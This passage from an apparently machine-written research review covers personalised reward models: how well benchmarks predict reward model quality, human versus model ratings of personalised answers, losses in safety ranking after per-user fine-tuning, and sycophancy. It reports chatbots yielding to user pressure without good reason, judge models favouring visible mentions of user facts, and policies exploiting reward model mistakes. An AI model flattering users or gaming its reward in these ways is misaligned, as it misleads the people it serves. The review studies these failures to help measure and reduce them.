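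Six models are too few to support the paper's claim that its benchmark is a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will work in practice. Correlations between random orderings of six models have a standard deviation of 0.45, so none of the observed correlations is distinguishable from zero. The most accurate reward model, at 71%, led to the best answers, but the least accurate, at 54%, came second. Without the least accurate model, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9.

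None of the six reward models received any information about the user in these tests. The results therefore show how well general reward models serve individual users, but not whether a more accurate personalised model would lead to better answers for them.

In these tests, the way a developer uses the reward matters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the untrained language model scored 0.14. Best-of-16 raised this to between 0.18 and 0.23 with every reward model. Reinforcement learning produced scores from 0.08 to 0.33, and with two of the six reward models the language model scored lower than it had before training. The researchers ran reinforcement learning without the usual penalty for drifting away from the original language model, which leaves more room for the language model to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

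Several design choices help explain why these studies are more encouraging than Pref-LaMP. In best-of-N sampling, a reward model scores complete answers, as it did in training, while in guided decoding it scores fragments. Accuracy should also predict quality better when both are tested against the same criteria. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the same list of requirements determines which answer in a pair is right and how the judge scores new text. In Pref-LaMP, the pairs mostly test whether a title fits the paper, while ROUGE-1 tests whether the title uses the author's words.

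Nobody in these experiments asked users which of the new answers they preferred. The title an author actually wrote is the closest evidence of the user's own judgement, but another good title can share few words with the real one.

### What people think of personalised answers

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* tested whether people agree with language models about which personalised answers are good. The researchers took facts about real chatbot users from their past conversations and kept those that at least two of three annotators considered relevant to a new prompt. Five language models then answered the prompt with and without these facts. The same annotators, who did not know which answer was which, rated their preference from 1 (strongly for the generic answer) to 5 (strongly for the personalised one), with 3 as neutral.

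The average rating was 3.18, and 54.6% of the personalised answers were no better than the generic ones. The personalised answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly better than their generic versions, while those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 were slightly worse. So using relevant facts about the user often didn't improve a language model's answer.

Language models that judged the same answers gave higher ratings than the human annotators, with averages between 3.41 and 4.02. Several of the models preferred answers that openly mentioned a fact about the user, such as "Given your interest in machine learning", but these mentions barely affected the human annotators' ratings. A judge with this bias could reward a method for making its personalisation visible, which is a reason to be cautious about best-of-N results without human judges.

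The researchers also trained reward models to predict the human ratings, but the predictions correlated only weakly with the actual ratings, at about 0.3. The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at 0.33, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what good personalisation looks like.

The three annotators judged on behalf of strangers, so the users themselves might have rated the answers differently. The experiment tested only in-context personalisation, and a reward model that had learned from a user's choices might have selected better answers.

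### Losses in safety and reasoning

A user's choices rarely show everything the user needs from an answer. For example, if a user always prefers short answers, a reward model trained on those choices may score an answer higher for leaving out a safety warning.

Dong and colleagues looked for such side effects, which they call the "personalization tax". They took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, and fine-tuned a separate copy for each user. They tested the copies on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs where one answer is safer, better reasoned or otherwise clearly better. For the simulated users of PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, the copies predicted the user's choices much better than the original, but their performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. For the human annotators of Reddit TL;DR, neither the predictions nor the RewardBench results changed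 much.

The loss therefore appeared where fine-tuning had changed the model's preferences most. But PersonalLLM's simulated users are reward models, so a copy may have learned the weaknesses of the model it was trained to imitate. The experiment also compares each copy with the original, and some of the loss could come from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, regardless of who supplied the choices.

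RewardBench tests which answers a reward model scores higher, not what a chatbot writes. In best-of-N sampling, a reward model that scores unsafe answers too highly can do harm only if the language model generates an unsafe answer among the N. Training a language model on the same scores is riskier because it can make unsafe answers more common.

A developer can limit the loss by keeping safety out of the personal part of the model. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding a hand-made safety feature, which would make this straightforward if the feature had the same weight for every user. A separate filter could also remove unsafe answers before the personalised model chooses one. Reasoning is harder to protect in these ways, because correctness is harder to check automatically than many kinds of unsafe content.

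### Flattery and agreement

In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) review evidence that training on human preferences teaches language models to agree with their users. They cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters and the reward models trained on their judgements sometimes prefer a convincing answer that agrees with the user to a correct one that doesn't. They also cite a mathematical result by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia that such a bias in the reward makes agreement more common under both RLHF and best-of-N sampling.

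A reward model with a small bias towards the user's opinion can make a language model agree with the user much more often. Suppose half of the language model's answers to a question agree with the user, and these score 0.5 points higher than the rest. Under the ideal formula for RLHF, where β multiplies the score, the share of answers that agree rises from 50% to 62% when β is 1. It rises to 92% when β is 5, which corresponds to a weaker penalty for drifting from the original language model. In best-of-8 sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of eight answers, the user would see a different view only if all eight disagreed with them, a 1 in 256 chance.

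A personalised reward model could make sycophancy worse. A global model can learn to favour whatever opinion a prompt expresses. A personalised one could also learn the user's opinions from past choices and favour answers that match them, even when the prompt doesn't reveal them. It might then predict the user's choices more accurately while the answers it favours become less useful.

Vishwarupe and colleagues ran a small test of how chatbots respond to pressure. In each conversation, the user made a debatable claim, such as that it was wise to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. After the model replied, the user insisted without giving a new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o in 81% of 100. Three annotators judged that Claude had a good reason in 18% of the cases where it changed its position, and GPT-4o in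 11%. The models resisted most often when the facts could settle the question, and least often on personal and professional matters.

The researchers present these results as an illustration, not an estimate of how chatbots usually behave. They wrote the conversations to put the models under pressure. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, and moving towards those is not necessarily a fault. The annotators also had to count unclear cases as giving in. Neither model used a personalised reward model, so the test can't show whether personalisation makes the problem worse.

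Personalisation could also reduce flattery for some users. A personalised reward model can learn that some people choose answers that challenge them, even if most users prefer agreement. It would then reward honest criticism for those people more than a global model does. But it would learn to reward flattery for everyone else, including people who would benefit from disagreement but don't choose it.

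Vishwarupe and colleagues doubt that more preference data of the same kind can solve the problem, because the raters' choices cause it. They propose adding to existing benchmarks a turn in which the user pressures the model, then checking whether the model still mentions other reasonable views and changes its position only when given a reason. Running this test on the same language model, guided once by a global reward model and once by a personalised one, would show whether personalisation makes flattery more common.
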